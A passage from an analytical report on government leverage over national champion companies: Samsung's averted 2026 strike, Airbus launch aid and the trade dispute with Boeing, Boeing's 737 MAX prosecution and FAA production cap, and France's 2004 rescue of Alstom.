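These rules avoid the main weakness of prosecution, because a government does not have to decide whether the economy can do without the leader. Suing directors or putting a hostile member on the board does not stop the factories, so the threat is more credible. But shareholders still have to win, and a Korean court refused to annul the 2015 merger, while others rejected former Samsung C&T shareholders' claims for damages. Korean civil courts also have no procedure like American discovery, which forces companies to hand over internal documents. The pension service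 remains one of the largest shareholders in Korean companies, so the reforms give its votes more weight too. If another president can tell it how to vote, some of the new power will go to the government.

### The strike that did not happen

In 2026 Samsung's unionized workers tested their own leverage over the company. Lee Byung-chul had vowed never to allow unions, and Samsung Electronics had none until the late 2010s. Reuters' *What are Samsung union workers demanding* (2026) traces the dispute to SK Hynix, which removed its limit on bonuses in 2025 and then paid bonuses more than three times as large as Samsung's. Many Samsung workers left for SK Hynix, and others joined the union.

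The union wanted Samsung to put 15 percent of operating profit into bonuses every year and abolish a cap that limited bonuses to half a worker's salary. Management offered 10 percent and a larger payment for one year only. Nearly 48,000 workers, 38 percent of the company's Korean workforce, signed up for an 18-day strike from 21 May. The government estimated that a stoppage would cost up to 1 trillion won a day, or about 21 million won per striker. A worker who earns 150 million won a year would lose about 0.6 million won for each working day on strike. Even if the government's estimate were four times too high, the strike would cost the company far more than the strikers.

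The state could limit the strike in two ways. A court ordered the union to maintain essential staffing, which Samsung put at 7,087 people. The labour minister could also order emergency arbitration, which bans a strike for up to 30 days while officials seek a settlement or impose one. According to The Korea Herald, ministers had used it only four times: at a shipbuilder in 1969, at Hyundai Motor in 1993, and against the pilots of Asiana and Korean Air in 2005. The prime minister publicly called it an option. Choi Seung-ho, the union's leader, had already played down that threat, saying that such an order could only postpone a walkout briefly and that his members would use the wait to get ready.

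On 19 May the union accepted a state mediator's proposal, but management refused it, saying the demands would undermine the basic principles of running a company. The labour minister stepped in the next afternoon. The two sides signed a deal about 90 minutes before the strike was due to begin, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung strike averted as labor, management reach tentative deal*. The strike never took place, and on 27 May the union announced that almost 74 percent of the 62,616 members who voted had approved the agreement.

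Samsung committed 10.5 percent of an agreed measure of performance to a new bonus for its chip workers, without a cap and for ten years. The percentage was close to management's offer, but the union had won on the cap and on making the bonus last. Samsung had good reason to resist a higher percentage. Its operating profit in the first quarter was 57.2 trillion won. At that pace, paying 15 percent instead of 10 would cost about 11 trillion won more a year, so two years of the difference would match the loss from a 20 trillion won strike. Profits will probably not stay that high for ten years, but management could reasonably fear a permanent concession more than one strike.

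Samsung's factories had kept running while its leader was in prison, but they could not have run normally without 48,000 of their workers. The workers shared in Samsung's leverage because they could stop production and the government could not tolerate a long stoppage. They could also leave for SK Hynix, which strengthened their bargaining position. The state avoided using its strongest power, and Samsung's owners paid for the settlement.

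The agreement favoured the chip division, and a smaller union representing consumer-electronics workers asked a court to block the vote. By early June, so many members had left the largest union that it had reportedly lost its majority status (Fan, 2026, *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks*).

Other unions had already noticed Samsung's settlement. The Straits Times' *Samsung's $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026) reports that some Samsung workers would receive more than $400,000. Workers at Kakao, which runs the country's largest messaging service, held their first strike in June, and Hyundai Motor's assembly workers stopped work for part of three days in July to demand up to 30 percent of profit. Business groups blamed the disputes on a recent law that strengthened unions, so Samsung's settlement may not be the only cause. SK's chairman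 has suggested that SK Hynix may have to change its bonuses if they harm shareholders or suppliers.

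## Launch aid for Airbus and the trade dispute with Boeing

Unlike Samsung, which bargains with one government, Airbus has usually dealt with three or four at once, and those governments set it up. In the late 1960s American companies built most of the world's airliners, and no single European country had the budget or the home market to compete with them. Sharing the cost let several governments have a champion that none of them could afford alone, but it also meant that none of them could control it alone.

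### From partnership to company

France and West Germany agreed in 1969 to develop the A300, a twin-engine wide-body airliner. Britain had joined the early planning but withdrew that year because it doubted the aircraft would sell. The British firm Hawker Siddeley stayed on to make the wings. In December 1970, France's Aérospatiale and a group of West German manufacturers formed Airbus Industrie, each taking half. Spain's CASA joined in 1971 with 4.2 percent. British Aerospace, then state-owned, joined in 1979 with 20 percent, which reduced the French and German shares to 37.9 percent each.

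Airbus Industrie was a partnership under French law. It sold and supported the aircraft, while the partners made the parts in their own factories and sold them to the partnership at agreed prices. Each country's share of the work roughly followed its share of ownership and of the development money. This arrangement gave every government jobs in return for its spending, but also gave the partners a reason to overcharge. If the British partner added 10 to the price of a wing, it received all 10 and bore only 2 of the partnership's extra cost through its 20 percent share. The partnership did not publish full accounts, so outsiders could not tell what an Airbus cost to build.

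In 2000 the French, German and Spanish partners merged to form EADS. Airbus became an ordinary company in 2001, with EADS owning 80 percent and the British partner, now BAE Systems, owning 20 percent. BAE sold its stake to EADS in 2006. That year Airbus found that wiring made in Hamburg did not fit the A380, its new double-deck airliner, partly because the German and French sites used different versions of the same design software. The aircraft reached customers about two years late, and Airbus expected the delay to cost it €4.8 billion in profit by 2010.

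Governments still influenced EADS through a pact between its main shareholders. The French state and the media group Lagardère on one side, and the German car maker Daimler on the other, could block important decisions. In September 2012 EADS and BAE announced that they wanted to merge. Britain wanted limits on the influence of the French and German states because BAE sold weapons to the Pentagon. France would not give up its right to own shares, and Germany wanted equal standing with France. The companies abandoned the merger in October, mainly because Chancellor Angela Merkel's government opposed it.

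Two months later the governments agreed to reform EADS, and shareholders approved the change in March 2013. France and Germany could each hold up to 12 percent and Spain about 4 percent, with a combined ceiling of 28 percent. The states lost their vetoes over strategy and kept special rights only over sensitive defence work. Most directors had to be independent. The old pact was ending anyway because Daimler and Lagardère wanted to sell their shares. Germany, which had relied on Daimler to represent it, got its own shares and parity with France. The reform gave managers most of the freedom they had hoped to gain from the merger.

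### How launch aid shares the risk

Suppose a new airliner costs €12 billion to develop. Governments lend €4 billion of this as launch aid, and the maker finds the other €8 billion. The maker pays the governments a levy of €5 million on every aircraft it sells, so they recover their €4 billion at the 800th sale. Each aircraft sells for €16 million more than it costs to build. Ignoring interest, the result depends on sales as follows.

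| € billion | 1,000 aircraft sold | 300 aircraft sold |
|---|---|---|
| Income above the cost of building the aircraft | 16.0 | 4.8 |
| Levy paid to governments | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| Governments' gain or loss | +1.0 | −2.5 |
| Maker's gain or loss | +3.0 | −4.7 |
| Maker's gain or loss if it had paid for everything itself | +4.0 | −7.2 |

If the aircraft fails, the governments bear about a third of the loss. With an ordinary loan, the maker would still owe the full €4 billion. Launch aid therefore makes the maker more willing to begin a risky project, though only slightly in this example. To expect a profit, it needs a 61 percent chance of selling 1,000 aircraft rather than 300, compared with 64 percent without aid.

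Interest matters more. If the governments wait an average of 12 years for their money and borrow at 4 percent, they need €6.4 billion back to break even, so they lose money even at 1,000 sales. A private lender who wanted 9 percent for taking the same risk would need more than €11 billion. The subsidy in launch aid is the difference between the terms the governments accept and those a private lender would demand. In the 1970s, Airbus's partners had sold few airliners and probably could not have raised the money privately on any terms.

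The A380 came closest to the bad case. Airbus launched it in December 2000 with launch aid from France, Germany, Britain and Spain. By 2006 the company thought it would have to sell 420 to break even. It delivered 251, the last in December 2021. Germany had lent €942 million, and about €600 million of that was outstanding when Airbus announced in 2019 that it would end production. Airbus's shareholders lost much more, because the company had paid for most of the development. By contrast, Airbus has delivered more than 12,000 aircraft of the smaller A320 family, which entered service in 1988. Governments can earn a good return on such a success if they keep collecting a levy after the loan is repaid.

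Foreign sales showed how well Airbus was performing, as they had for the chaebol, but Airbus faced little penalty for selling badly. If an aircraft sold poorly, Airbus repaid less of its launch aid, and the governments could hardly refuse to finance the next model without endangering factories in their own countries.

### The 1992 agreement and the two cases

As Airbus won customers, American manufacturers complained that they were competing against a company backed by European governments. In 1992 the United States and the European Community agreed to limit launch aid to 33 percent of an aircraft's development cost. Governments could provide the aid only if the maker was likely to repay it within 17 years, with interest at or slightly above their own borrowing cost. The agreement also limited indirect support, such as publicly funded research that helps civil aircraft, to 3 percent of the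 industry's civil sales. This limit mostly affected the United States, where NASA and the Pentagon paid for much of the industry's research.

In 2003 Airbus delivered more airliners than Boeing for the first time. The next year the United States withdrew from the agreement and complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), and the EU immediately filed its own complaint.

In the American case, the WTO's appeal judges ruled in 2011 that European governments had lent to Airbus on better-than-market terms and that Boeing had lost sales as a result. They did not forbid launch aid as such, and they overturned a finding that some of the A380 loans were export subsidies, which WTO rules ban outright. In the European case, judges found in 2012 that NASA and Pentagon research money, federal tax breaks for exporters and tax cuts in Washington State had unfairly helped Boeing. The panel that first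 heard the case had counted at least $5.3 billion of subsidies to Boeing between 1989 and 2006. The research money had helped Boeing develop the technology for its 787 sooner, and the tax breaks had let it charge less.

Each side then accused the other of failing to comply. The WTO cannot fine a government, but it can let the injured side impose tariffs. Blenkinsop reports in *Les États-Unis et l'Union européenne approchent de la date butoir* that the WTO allowed the United States to target $7.5 billion of European goods in 2019, and allowed the EU to target $4 billion of American goods a year later. These amounts are the yearly value of goods that the tariffs may cover, so a 25 percent tariff on all $7.5 billion would raise at most about $1.9 billion. The United States imposed tariffs of 10 percent, later 15, on Airbus aircraft and 25 percent on products such as cheese, wine and whisky.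 The EU responded with tariffs on Boeing aircraft, tobacco and spirits. Makers of cheese and whisky had received no launch aid, but their losses gave them a reason to press their governments to settle.

Both sides made some concessions in 2020. Washington State repealed Boeing's preferential tax rate, and Airbus agreed to pay France and Spain higher interest on their loans for the A350, a long-haul airliner.

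### The truce of 2021 and what followed it

In June 2021 the United States and the EU agreed to suspend their tariffs for five years. They also agreed that any funding for developing or producing large airliners should be on market terms. The American suspension began on 11 July for the EU and a week earlier for Britain, which had to negotiate separately because it had left the EU, according to Air Freight News' *US, U.K. reach Boeing-Airbus truce following EU agreement*. HeraldNet's *EU, US reach deal to end Airbus-Boeing trade dispute* quotes a former American trade official, William Reinsch, as saying that the two sides had "kicked the can down the road" on whether Airbus must repay past subsidies. One reason to settle was competition from Comac, a state-owned Chinese aircraft maker. The White House's *Fact Sheet U.S.-EU Understanding on a Cooperative Framework for Large Civil Aircraft*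 (2021) says the two sides will act together against China's practices in the industry.

The tariffs did not return when the five-year suspension ended in July 2026. The EU extended its suspension from 11 July because the United States had not reimposed its own tariffs, and it kept the extension under review, according to *EU-US Boeing Airbus dispute*, a notice from the grain traders' association Gafta. The Business Times' *Boeing asks US to intervene over record EU loan to Airbus* describes the truce as extended indefinitely.

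On 29 June, four days after the EU decided to extend its suspension of tariffs, the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, announced €3 billion in loans to Airbus, the bank's largest corporate financing ever. Boeing asked the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, to demand the full terms, and pointed out that the loans would support investment up to 2030, the year in which Airbus planned to begin developing a successor to the A320. On 26 October Greer said that he still had no details and the loans could break the truce. Naharnet's *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk* (2026) reports that an EU spokesperson replied that the loans paid for research across civil aviation, defence and security and were not launch aid for a new aircraft. The dispute was still open at the beginning of December, but neither side had brought back its tariffs.

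The dispute depends on the loan's interest rate, which is not public. If Airbus pays half a percentage point less than a commercial bank would charge, it saves €15 million a year on €3 billion, very little for a company with sales of about €69 billion in 2024. At the market rate, the loan contains no subsidy, whatever its size. Airbus's finance chief said that the rate was "completely at market level". But NTV's *ABD devreye girebilir* (2026) reports that the lending bank's president, Nadia Calviño, presented the loan as proof that Europe could quickly support its own champions. That seems inconsistent with a loan that any bank would have made. Airbus may have wanted the size or length of the loan more than a low rate. The WTO called earlier loans from the same bank subsidies but rejected American claims about the role they had played.

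In USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty*, Greer lists the loan alongside EU fines on Google as evidence that Europe targets successful American companies. The truce protects the aircraft trade less well if either government can use a quarrel over Airbus as leverage in another dispute.

### Who gained from Airbus

European governments defended their spending partly by arguing that Airbus would stop Boeing from charging what it liked. Economists have tested this argument by estimating what the market would have looked like without Airbus or its subsidies.

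Neven and Seabright (1995), in *European Industrial Policy: The Airbus Case*, estimated costs and demand for airliners and then simulated the industry with and without Airbus. They found that Europe probably gained, mainly because Airbus took profits that American manufacturers would otherwise have earned, while airlines gained only modestly from lower prices. A new competitor reduces makers' margins, but it lowers prices less in this industry than in most because aircraft get cheaper to build with practice, and dividing production gives each maker less practice. By a common rule of thumb, the labour needed for each aircraft falls by a fifth each time a maker's total output doubles. If two makers build 500 aircraft each instead of one building 1,000, the last aircraft from each takes 25 percent more labour than the thousandth would have taken.

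Irwin and Pavcnik (2004), in *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited*, studied how the 1992 agreement limiting subsidies affected aircraft prices. They estimated how airlines choose between wide-body aircraft according to price, size and range, and used this to infer the makers' costs. After the agreement, prices rose by about 3 percent, which fits a rise of about 5 percent in the cost of building each aircraft. The estimate compares prices before and after 1992, so other changes in those years could explain part of the rise. It does suggest that European taxpayers had been making aircraft cheaper for airlines everywhere, including American ones.

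They also simulated the A380's entry and found that it would take up to 14.8 percentage points of the long-range wide-body market from Boeing's 747, but even more from Airbus's other wide-body aircraft. A government that bases a loan for a new model on the model's total sales can therefore overestimate how much the maker gains.

Both studies probably understate what Airbus is worth to airlines today. Lockheed stopped making airliners in the 1980s, and Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas, its last large American competitor, in 1997. Without Airbus, an airline that wanted a large jet would have had almost no alternative to Boeing, although McDonnell Douglas might have lasted longer if it had not had to compete with Airbus.

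### Who could threaten whom

At first Airbus needed the governments more than they needed Airbus, because no private lender would take their place. That changed as it became profitable. Germany promised €1.1 billion for the A350, then withheld about €600 million while demanding guarantees of more work in Germany. Airbus could by then pay for development itself, so it went ahead without the rest of the money, and withholding loans no longer gave Germany much leverage.

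Governments have more leverage over Airbus through its factories. Britain makes the wings for most Airbus aircraft, and moving that work would take years and cost enormous sums. In January 2019 Airbus's chief executive, Tom Enders, warned that the company might build future wings elsewhere if Britain left the EU without a deal, and said that other countries would love to have the work. Britain left with a deal in 2020, and the wings are still made there. The threat was credible only for future aircraft, so governments compete hardest for work when Airbus is about to begin a new model.

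Airbus has also spread its job cuts between countries. When it planned to cut 10,000 jobs in 2007, it assigned 4,300 to France, 3,700 to Germany, 1,600 to Britain and 400 to Spain. In 2020, seven years after the states lost their vetoes, it announced 5,000 cuts in France and 5,100 in Germany. Political caution may partly explain why the French and German figures are similar, but they also reflect where the factories are.

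Boeing has played American states against one another in much the same way. In 2013 it invited them to bid for the assembly of its 777X, and Washington State kept the work by extending tax breaks worth an estimated $8.7 billion to 2040. The state did not require Boeing to maintain a set number of jobs in return, and the company later cut thousands there. In October 2020, months after the state repealed the preferential tax rate, Boeing decided to move all assembly of the 787 to South Carolina. Demand for the aircraft had collapsed in the pandemic, so the company had reason to close one of its two assembly lines anyway.

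Washington could hurt Airbus with tariffs on its aircraft, but American airlines would pay much of the tariff. Airbus has also assembled A320s in Mobile, Alabama, since 2015, and it buys engines and other parts from American suppliers. In July 2026 the Commerce Department found that imports of aircraft and engines threatened national security, but President Trump imposed no tariffs and ordered 180 days of negotiations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *No Section 232 Tariffs on Aircraft and Engines as U.S. Pursues Negotiations*. Holland & Knight's *U.S. Proposes 10 Percent Tariff On Brazilian Aircraft, Threatening Zero-Tariff Aviation Regime* (2026) partly credits the American aviation industry, which overwhelmingly opposed tariffs. The negotiating period ends in early January 2027.

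The EU has little room to give way either. Airbus provides 135,000 jobs in Europe, and the trade scholar Marc Busch sees "no way Europe backs away from this one" (Rogelberg 2026, *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce*). But each side's airlines also need the other side's manufacturer. At the end of 2024 Airbus had orders for about 8,660 aircraft, which would take about eleven years to fill at that year's pace of 766 deliveries. An airline that gives up on Boeing joins the back of that queue, which limits how harshly the US government can treat Boeing, even over safety.

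## Boeing's safety regulators and prosecutors

Boeing's 2023 sales of about $78 billion equalled roughly 0.3 percent of US GDP, a far smaller share than Samsung's in South Korea. But the United States cannot easily do without Boeing because no other American company makes large airliners. After two of its new aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, the government used both criminal law and safety regulation against the company, and regulation cost it far more.

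### The last American maker of large airliners

McDonnell Douglas, Boeing's last domestic rival, was winning few airline orders by the mid-1990s. In 1996 the Pentagon dropped it from the competition to build the fighter that became the F-35. That December, Boeing agreed to buy McDonnell Douglas for about $13 billion in shares. The Federal Trade Commission cleared the merger without conditions in July 1997 because it judged that the company could no longer compete for airline customers. The European Union threatened to block the deal until Boeing promised not to enforce 20-year exclusive contracts with three American airlines.

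The merger removed little competition at the time, but the government lost a second set of factories and engineers that it might later have helped revive. A new company would need many billions of dollars and about a decade to develop one large airliner.

Boeing also makes tankers, fighters, military helicopters and submarine-hunting aircraft. Its defence and space division brings in about a third of its revenue, according to Air Freight News' *Boeing in talks to preserve US government contracts business*. In March 2025 the Air Force chose Boeing to build its next fighter, the F-47. Boeing is usually ranked as the largest US exporter.

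### Company employees who certify aircraft for the government

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design and confirm that each aircraft matches it. The agency does not have enough engineers to check every part, so the law lets it delegate much of the work to manufacturers. At Boeing, a unit of employees paid by the company and supervised by the FAA reviews tests and drawings and approves them on the agency's behalf.

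Supporters of the system argue that a manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best and that relying on them saves the public the cost of hiring its own. But these engineers may have to refuse an approval that their managers want. In 2020 Congress made it illegal for managers to put undue pressure on them. In 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations that included interfering with such employees' independence, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). Boeing takes in that much in less than half an hour. The FAA alleged that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed one of its members to approve a 737 MAX that did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time.

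Delegation also weakens the FAA's position, because without Boeing's engineers it could not certify aircraft at anything like the present pace.

### What Boeing hid about the 737 MAX

Boeing began developing the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient version of Airbus's A320. The MAX's larger engines made the nose rise during steep, tightening turns at high speed, a maneuver that airline pilots would rarely make but that regulators test. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail.

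At first MCAS could activate only in that turn, at between about 0.6 and 0.8 times the speed of sound. Boeing later extended the range down to 0.2, which covers the speeds just after takeoff. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, Boeing admitted that it disclosed this change to the FAA officials who judged whether the aircraft was safe to fly, but not to the separate group that decided how much training pilots needed.

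Boeing wanted the FAA to require only a few hours of study on a computer or tablet for MAX pilots. Training in a full flight simulator would have cost airlines much more and made the plane less attractive to them. In November 2016 the MAX's chief technical pilot found in a simulator that the MCAS software was working at low speed. He wrote to a fellow pilot, "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Neither pilot corrected what the regulators had been told, and he asked the FAA to delete MCAS from its training report. The FAA did so and required only the computer course, so the airlines' manuals did not mention MCAS.

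On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed shortly after takeoff, killing 157. In both cases a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly forced the nose down. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and the FAA did not let it fly again until November 2020.

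The fraud concerned a decision that the FAA had not delegated to Boeing but could make only with Boeing's information, so ending delegation would not have prevented it. Delegation mattered more to the design of MCAS, because the FAA had left much of the system's safety assessment to Boeing's engineers.

### The criminal case

In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and at once signed a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends a criminal charge while the firm meets set conditions. Boeing had to improve its safeguards against fraud for three years. It agreed to a total of $2.51 billion, of which $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines, including sums it had already paid them. The criminal fine was $243.6 million, the estimated amount Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training. A fine equal to the gain deters fraud only if the company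 is sure to be caught. If the chance of being caught were one in two, the company would still expect to gain $121.8 million.

On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement's term ended, a panel filling an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Everyone on board survived. In May prosecutors found that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme, and in July the company agreed to plead guilty.

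Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December 2024, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of an independent monitor. He also objected that diversity policies might make race a factor in the choice (Fortune, 2025). In May 2025, weeks before the trial was due to begin, prosecutors signed the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), which required Boeing to admit the facts but not to plead guilty.

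| | 2021 agreement | 2024 plea deal (rejected) | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | No | Yes | No |
| New fine | $243.6 million | $243.6 million | $243.6 million |
| New money for victims' families | $500 million | For the court to decide | $444.5 million |
| Required spending on compliance and safety | No fixed sum | $455 million | $455 million |
| Outside supervision | None; Boeing reported on itself | Independent monitor | Consultant chosen by Boeing |

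Judge O'Connor dismissed the charge against Boeing in November 2025, although he thought the agreement inadequate and had once suggested that Boeing's crime might be the "deadliest corporate crime in U.S. history". In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, he explained that a judge may not refuse a dismissal merely because he disagrees with prosecutors about the public interest. To refuse, he would have needed evidence of bad faith, such as a bribe.

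An appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2026 and refused to reconsider in May, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. The court had told the families in 2023 that their challenge to the first agreement was premature, but it now held that the challenge was moot because Boeing's breach had ended that agreement. Paul Cassell, the families' lawyer, attacks this reversal in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026).

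Korean presidents pardoned Samsung's leaders after courts had convicted them. Boeing avoided a conviction, and in 2022 a jury acquitted its former chief technical pilot, the only person prosecutors charged.

### What a felony conviction could have meant

Federal agencies can bar a company convicted of a felony from new contracts, a penalty called debarment. An agency must first judge that the company is not a responsible supplier, according to Government Contracting Update's *Felon Or Not, Boeing's Federal Contracting Fortune Seems Secure*. Fortune's *Boeing's guilty plea to criminal charge means it now needs a Pentagon* (2024) reports that Boeing began talks with the Pentagon about keeping its contracts when it agreed to plead guilty in 2024. Andrew Charlton, an aviation consultant, told Airforce Technology that work already under contract would be impossible without a waiver.

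Investors do not seem to have feared debarment. Shepardson reported for Reuters that Boeing's shares rose 3.4 percent on the morning after the plea deal became public.

In 2003 the Air Force found that Boeing had used documents stolen from Lockheed Martin to win satellite launches. It suspended three Boeing units from new contracts for 20 months and moved about $1 billion of launches to Lockheed. It could do this because Lockheed also had a suitable rocket. When Boeing settled the criminal investigation in 2006, the Air Force cited a "compelling national interest" in keeping the company eligible, according to The National Interest's *Time to Break Up Boeing*. That December Boeing and Lockheed merged their launch businesses, which left the Air Force without the alternative it had used.

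The Pentagon has no second supplier ready for tankers already in service or a fighter under development. A threat to ban the whole company would be as hard to believe as the threat of closure in the bargaining example. The Air Force awarded Boeing the F-47 contract while the criminal charge was still pending.

### The cap on 737 production

Within weeks of the door-panel failure, the FAA capped Boeing's 737 MAX production at 38 a month. Boeing had planned to reach about 50 a month by 2025 or 2026. Khaleej Times' *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (2026) calls the cap unprecedented.

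The FAA raised the limit on 737 MAX production to 42 a month in October 2025, after checking measures such as how much unfinished work moved down the assembly line. In May 2026 it cleared Boeing to build 47 a month. AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says* describes the first increase as the end of the cap, but The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production* describes output as still capped at 42 the following May. Either way, inspectors reviewed the factory before each increase.

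By autumn 2026, Boeing was taking longer than planned to stabilize 737 MAX production at 47 a month because it could not make wings fast enough, according to Airways Magazine's *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*. Regulatory permission was no longer the main obstacle. Boeing hopes to reach 52 a month in 2027.

If a 737 MAX sells for about $55 million, building 42 a month instead of 38 brings in about $2.6 billion more a year. If customers wait, the lower rate only delays that revenue, but in the meantime Boeing still has to pay for its factories and the interest on more than $50 billion of debt.

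The cap of 38 aircraft a month did not always limit Boeing's output. Boeing delivered only 265 737s in 2024, about 22 a month, partly because of a seven-week strike, and production did not reach 38 a month until well into 2025. Boeing's quality problems and the time it took to fix them under inspection held output down for longer than the cap did. The grounding of 2019 and 2020 is clearer evidence of what regulators can do. It cost Boeing more than $20 billion, about 80 times the 2021 fine.

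### Aircraft orders as trade diplomacy

While the FAA was limiting production, the White House was helping Boeing sell aircraft. ETV Bharat's *Trump And Boeing Say China Agreed To Buy 200 Aircraft* (2026) lists orders that followed President Trump's meetings with foreign leaders. Qatar Airways ordered up to 210 aircraft in May 2025, during Trump's visit to the Gulf. In August, during the South Korean president's visit to Washington, Korean Air completed a deal worth about $50 billion for more than 100 aircraft, spare engines and maintenance. Turkish Airlines announced plans for 225 aircraft in September, a day after Turkey's president met Trump.

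In May 2026 China agreed to buy 200 Boeing aircraft, its first large order from the company since 2017. Geo News' *Trump-backed Boeing China deal confirmed, 200 aircraft initial order announced* (2026) cites an estimate that the order is worth $17 billion to $19 billion. Boeing's shares fell nearly 4 percent when Trump gave the number, because analysts had expected about 500. Trump spoke of a promise of 750 if the first 200 went well. In November, after another meeting with Xi Jinping, he predicted that China would buy another 250, according to AsiaOne's *Trump thinks China will buy another 250 Boeing airplanes* (2026).

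The White House could present these orders as a source of American jobs and as progress on the trade deficit. Foreign governments could offer them easily, since their airlines needed aircraft anyway. Boeing regained access to China, where Airbus had won about 700 orders and commitments since 2022, and Boeing publicly thanked the Trump administration.

In April 2026, Boeing had a backlog of more than 6,200 aircraft, and a new customer for a 737 MAX would have to wait until the 2030s. An extra order therefore creates few jobs soon, though it makes Boeing's future income more secure. The US government had caused some of Boeing's trouble in China. Li Hanming, an expert on Chinese aviation, told Geo News that buyers were wary because the United States had threatened in 2025 to restrict exports of spare parts.

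### Prosecutors and regulators compared

Prosecutors can argue that a trial would have won little more. The fine, counting what Boeing paid in 2021, came to $487.2 million, the legal maximum for the charge. Prosecutors stressed in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government Status Report and Consent Motion to Continue the Motions in Limine* (2025) that the settlement brought money and commitments at once and avoided the risk of an acquittal. Relatives of more than 110 of the 346 victims supported the settlement or did not oppose it. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), which defends business interests, judged that a company could hardly hope for a better outcome, short of facing no charges.

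O'Connor called the risk of acquittal "unserious", because Boeing had signed a confession in 2021 and promised not to dispute it at trial. Prosecutors pointed out that a jury had acquitted the pilot, but he had argued that he was a scapegoat for the company, which Boeing could not do.

The prosecutors were right about the fine. But after a conviction, the court could have put Boeing on probation for up to five years under a monitor the company did not choose. Prosecutors gave up that control partly because they were relying on the FAA, which already had full-time inspectors in Boeing's factories, to supervise the company.

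The FAA could constrain Boeing more than prosecutors could because its penalties came in small steps. It could hold output at 38 planes a month without closing a factory or depriving the Air Force of a tanker, so Boeing had no reason to doubt that the limit would stay. The cap also put the burden of acting on Boeing, since it stayed in place until the company satisfied the inspectors, and every month of delay cost the company money. Prosecutors, by contrast, had to prove a crime or strike a deal, and their case grew older while they tried.

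The FAA answers to the same president who helps sell Boeing's aircraft abroad, so it could come under pressure to approve production increases too soon. That would also hurt Boeing if foreign regulators stopped trusting the agency. China grounded the MAX in 2019 before the United States did, and its airlines did not resume flying it until January 2023, more than two years after the FAA cleared it.

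## Rescues and blocked mergers: Alstom and Siemens

American regulators cleared the merger that left Boeing as the country's only maker of large airliners. No European government could have done this alone, because the European Commission, the EU's executive, rules on large mergers and on state aid to companies. Alstom, a French maker of trains and, until 2015, of power-station equipment, shows how far a state can control who owns its champion. France rescued Alstom in 2004, but the Commission restricted the rescue. In 2014, France set terms when the American group General Electric (GE) bid for Alstom's energy business. In 2017, it backed Alstom's merger with the rail business of Siemens, its German competitor, which the Commission later blocked.

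### The rescue of 2004

Alstom lost €1.38 billion on sales of €21.4 billion in the year to March 2003. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 7 July 2004 on the aid measures* (2004) attributes the loss to faulty gas turbines, troublesome trains in Britain and the insolvency of a cruise line that was a customer of its shipyard. Alstom's debts were 581 percent of its equity, about the ratio Daewoo reported shortly before it failed. Customers for trains and power stations want a bank guarantee that the supplier will finish the job. As banks lost confidence in Alstom, they offered fewer guarantees, and without them it could not take new orders.

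In August 2003 France agreed with 32 banks on a rescue in which the state would buy shares in Alstom. The Commission prepared an order to suspend the purchase and gave France until 22 September to change the plan, as MarineLink's *EC Investigation of Proposed French Support of Shipyard* (2003) reported. France replaced the shares with bonds that would convert into shares only if the Commission approved.

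France told the Commission that Alstom's bankruptcy would eliminate 216,400 jobs. Three-quarters of these were outside Alstom, and the estimate seems to assume that few of its suppliers would find other customers. Siemens replied that the markets would stay competitive if Alstom disappeared. Many customers disagreed, and feared that nobody could maintain the complex equipment they had already bought.

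The French economy minister, Nicolas Sarkozy, and the competition commissioner, Mario Monti, settled the terms of Alstom's rescue in May 2004, and the Commission approved them in July. Alstom had already sold businesses that made up a fifth of its sales and had to sell about another tenth. For four years it could not spend more than €200 million on any rail acquisition in Europe. France had to sell its shares within a year of Alstom regaining an investment-grade credit rating, and within four years at the latest. France also had to stop requiring officials to consult SNCF, the state railway and a major Alstom customer, before certifying trains as safe.

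The state's risk also fell. Under the September 2003 plan, the state would have covered 65 percent of any losses on €3.5 billion of bank guarantees. Under the final plan, Alstom covered the first €700 million of losses, and the state covered nearly all of the next €1.3 billion. A loss of €1 billion would have cost the state €650 million under the earlier plan but only about €290 million under the final one.

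France was slow to meet its commitments. By early 2005 Monti's successor, Neelie Kroes, was pressing it to do so, according to Agence Europe's *France, which has not fulfilled obligations on rescue aid to Alstom* (2005). Alstom also had to find industrial partners, which the French state could not control unless the Commission agreed. Electrical Review's *France disappointed with Brussels' decision* mentions speculation that this condition was meant to push Alstom towards Siemens.

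Alstom stayed French when the state sold its 21 percent stake in 2006 to Bouygues, a French construction and telecoms group, for about €2 billion. The state had paid a little over €700 million, so it made a profit of about €1.3 billion. Bouygues also took half of Alstom's hydropower business, for which the Commission had required a joint venture.

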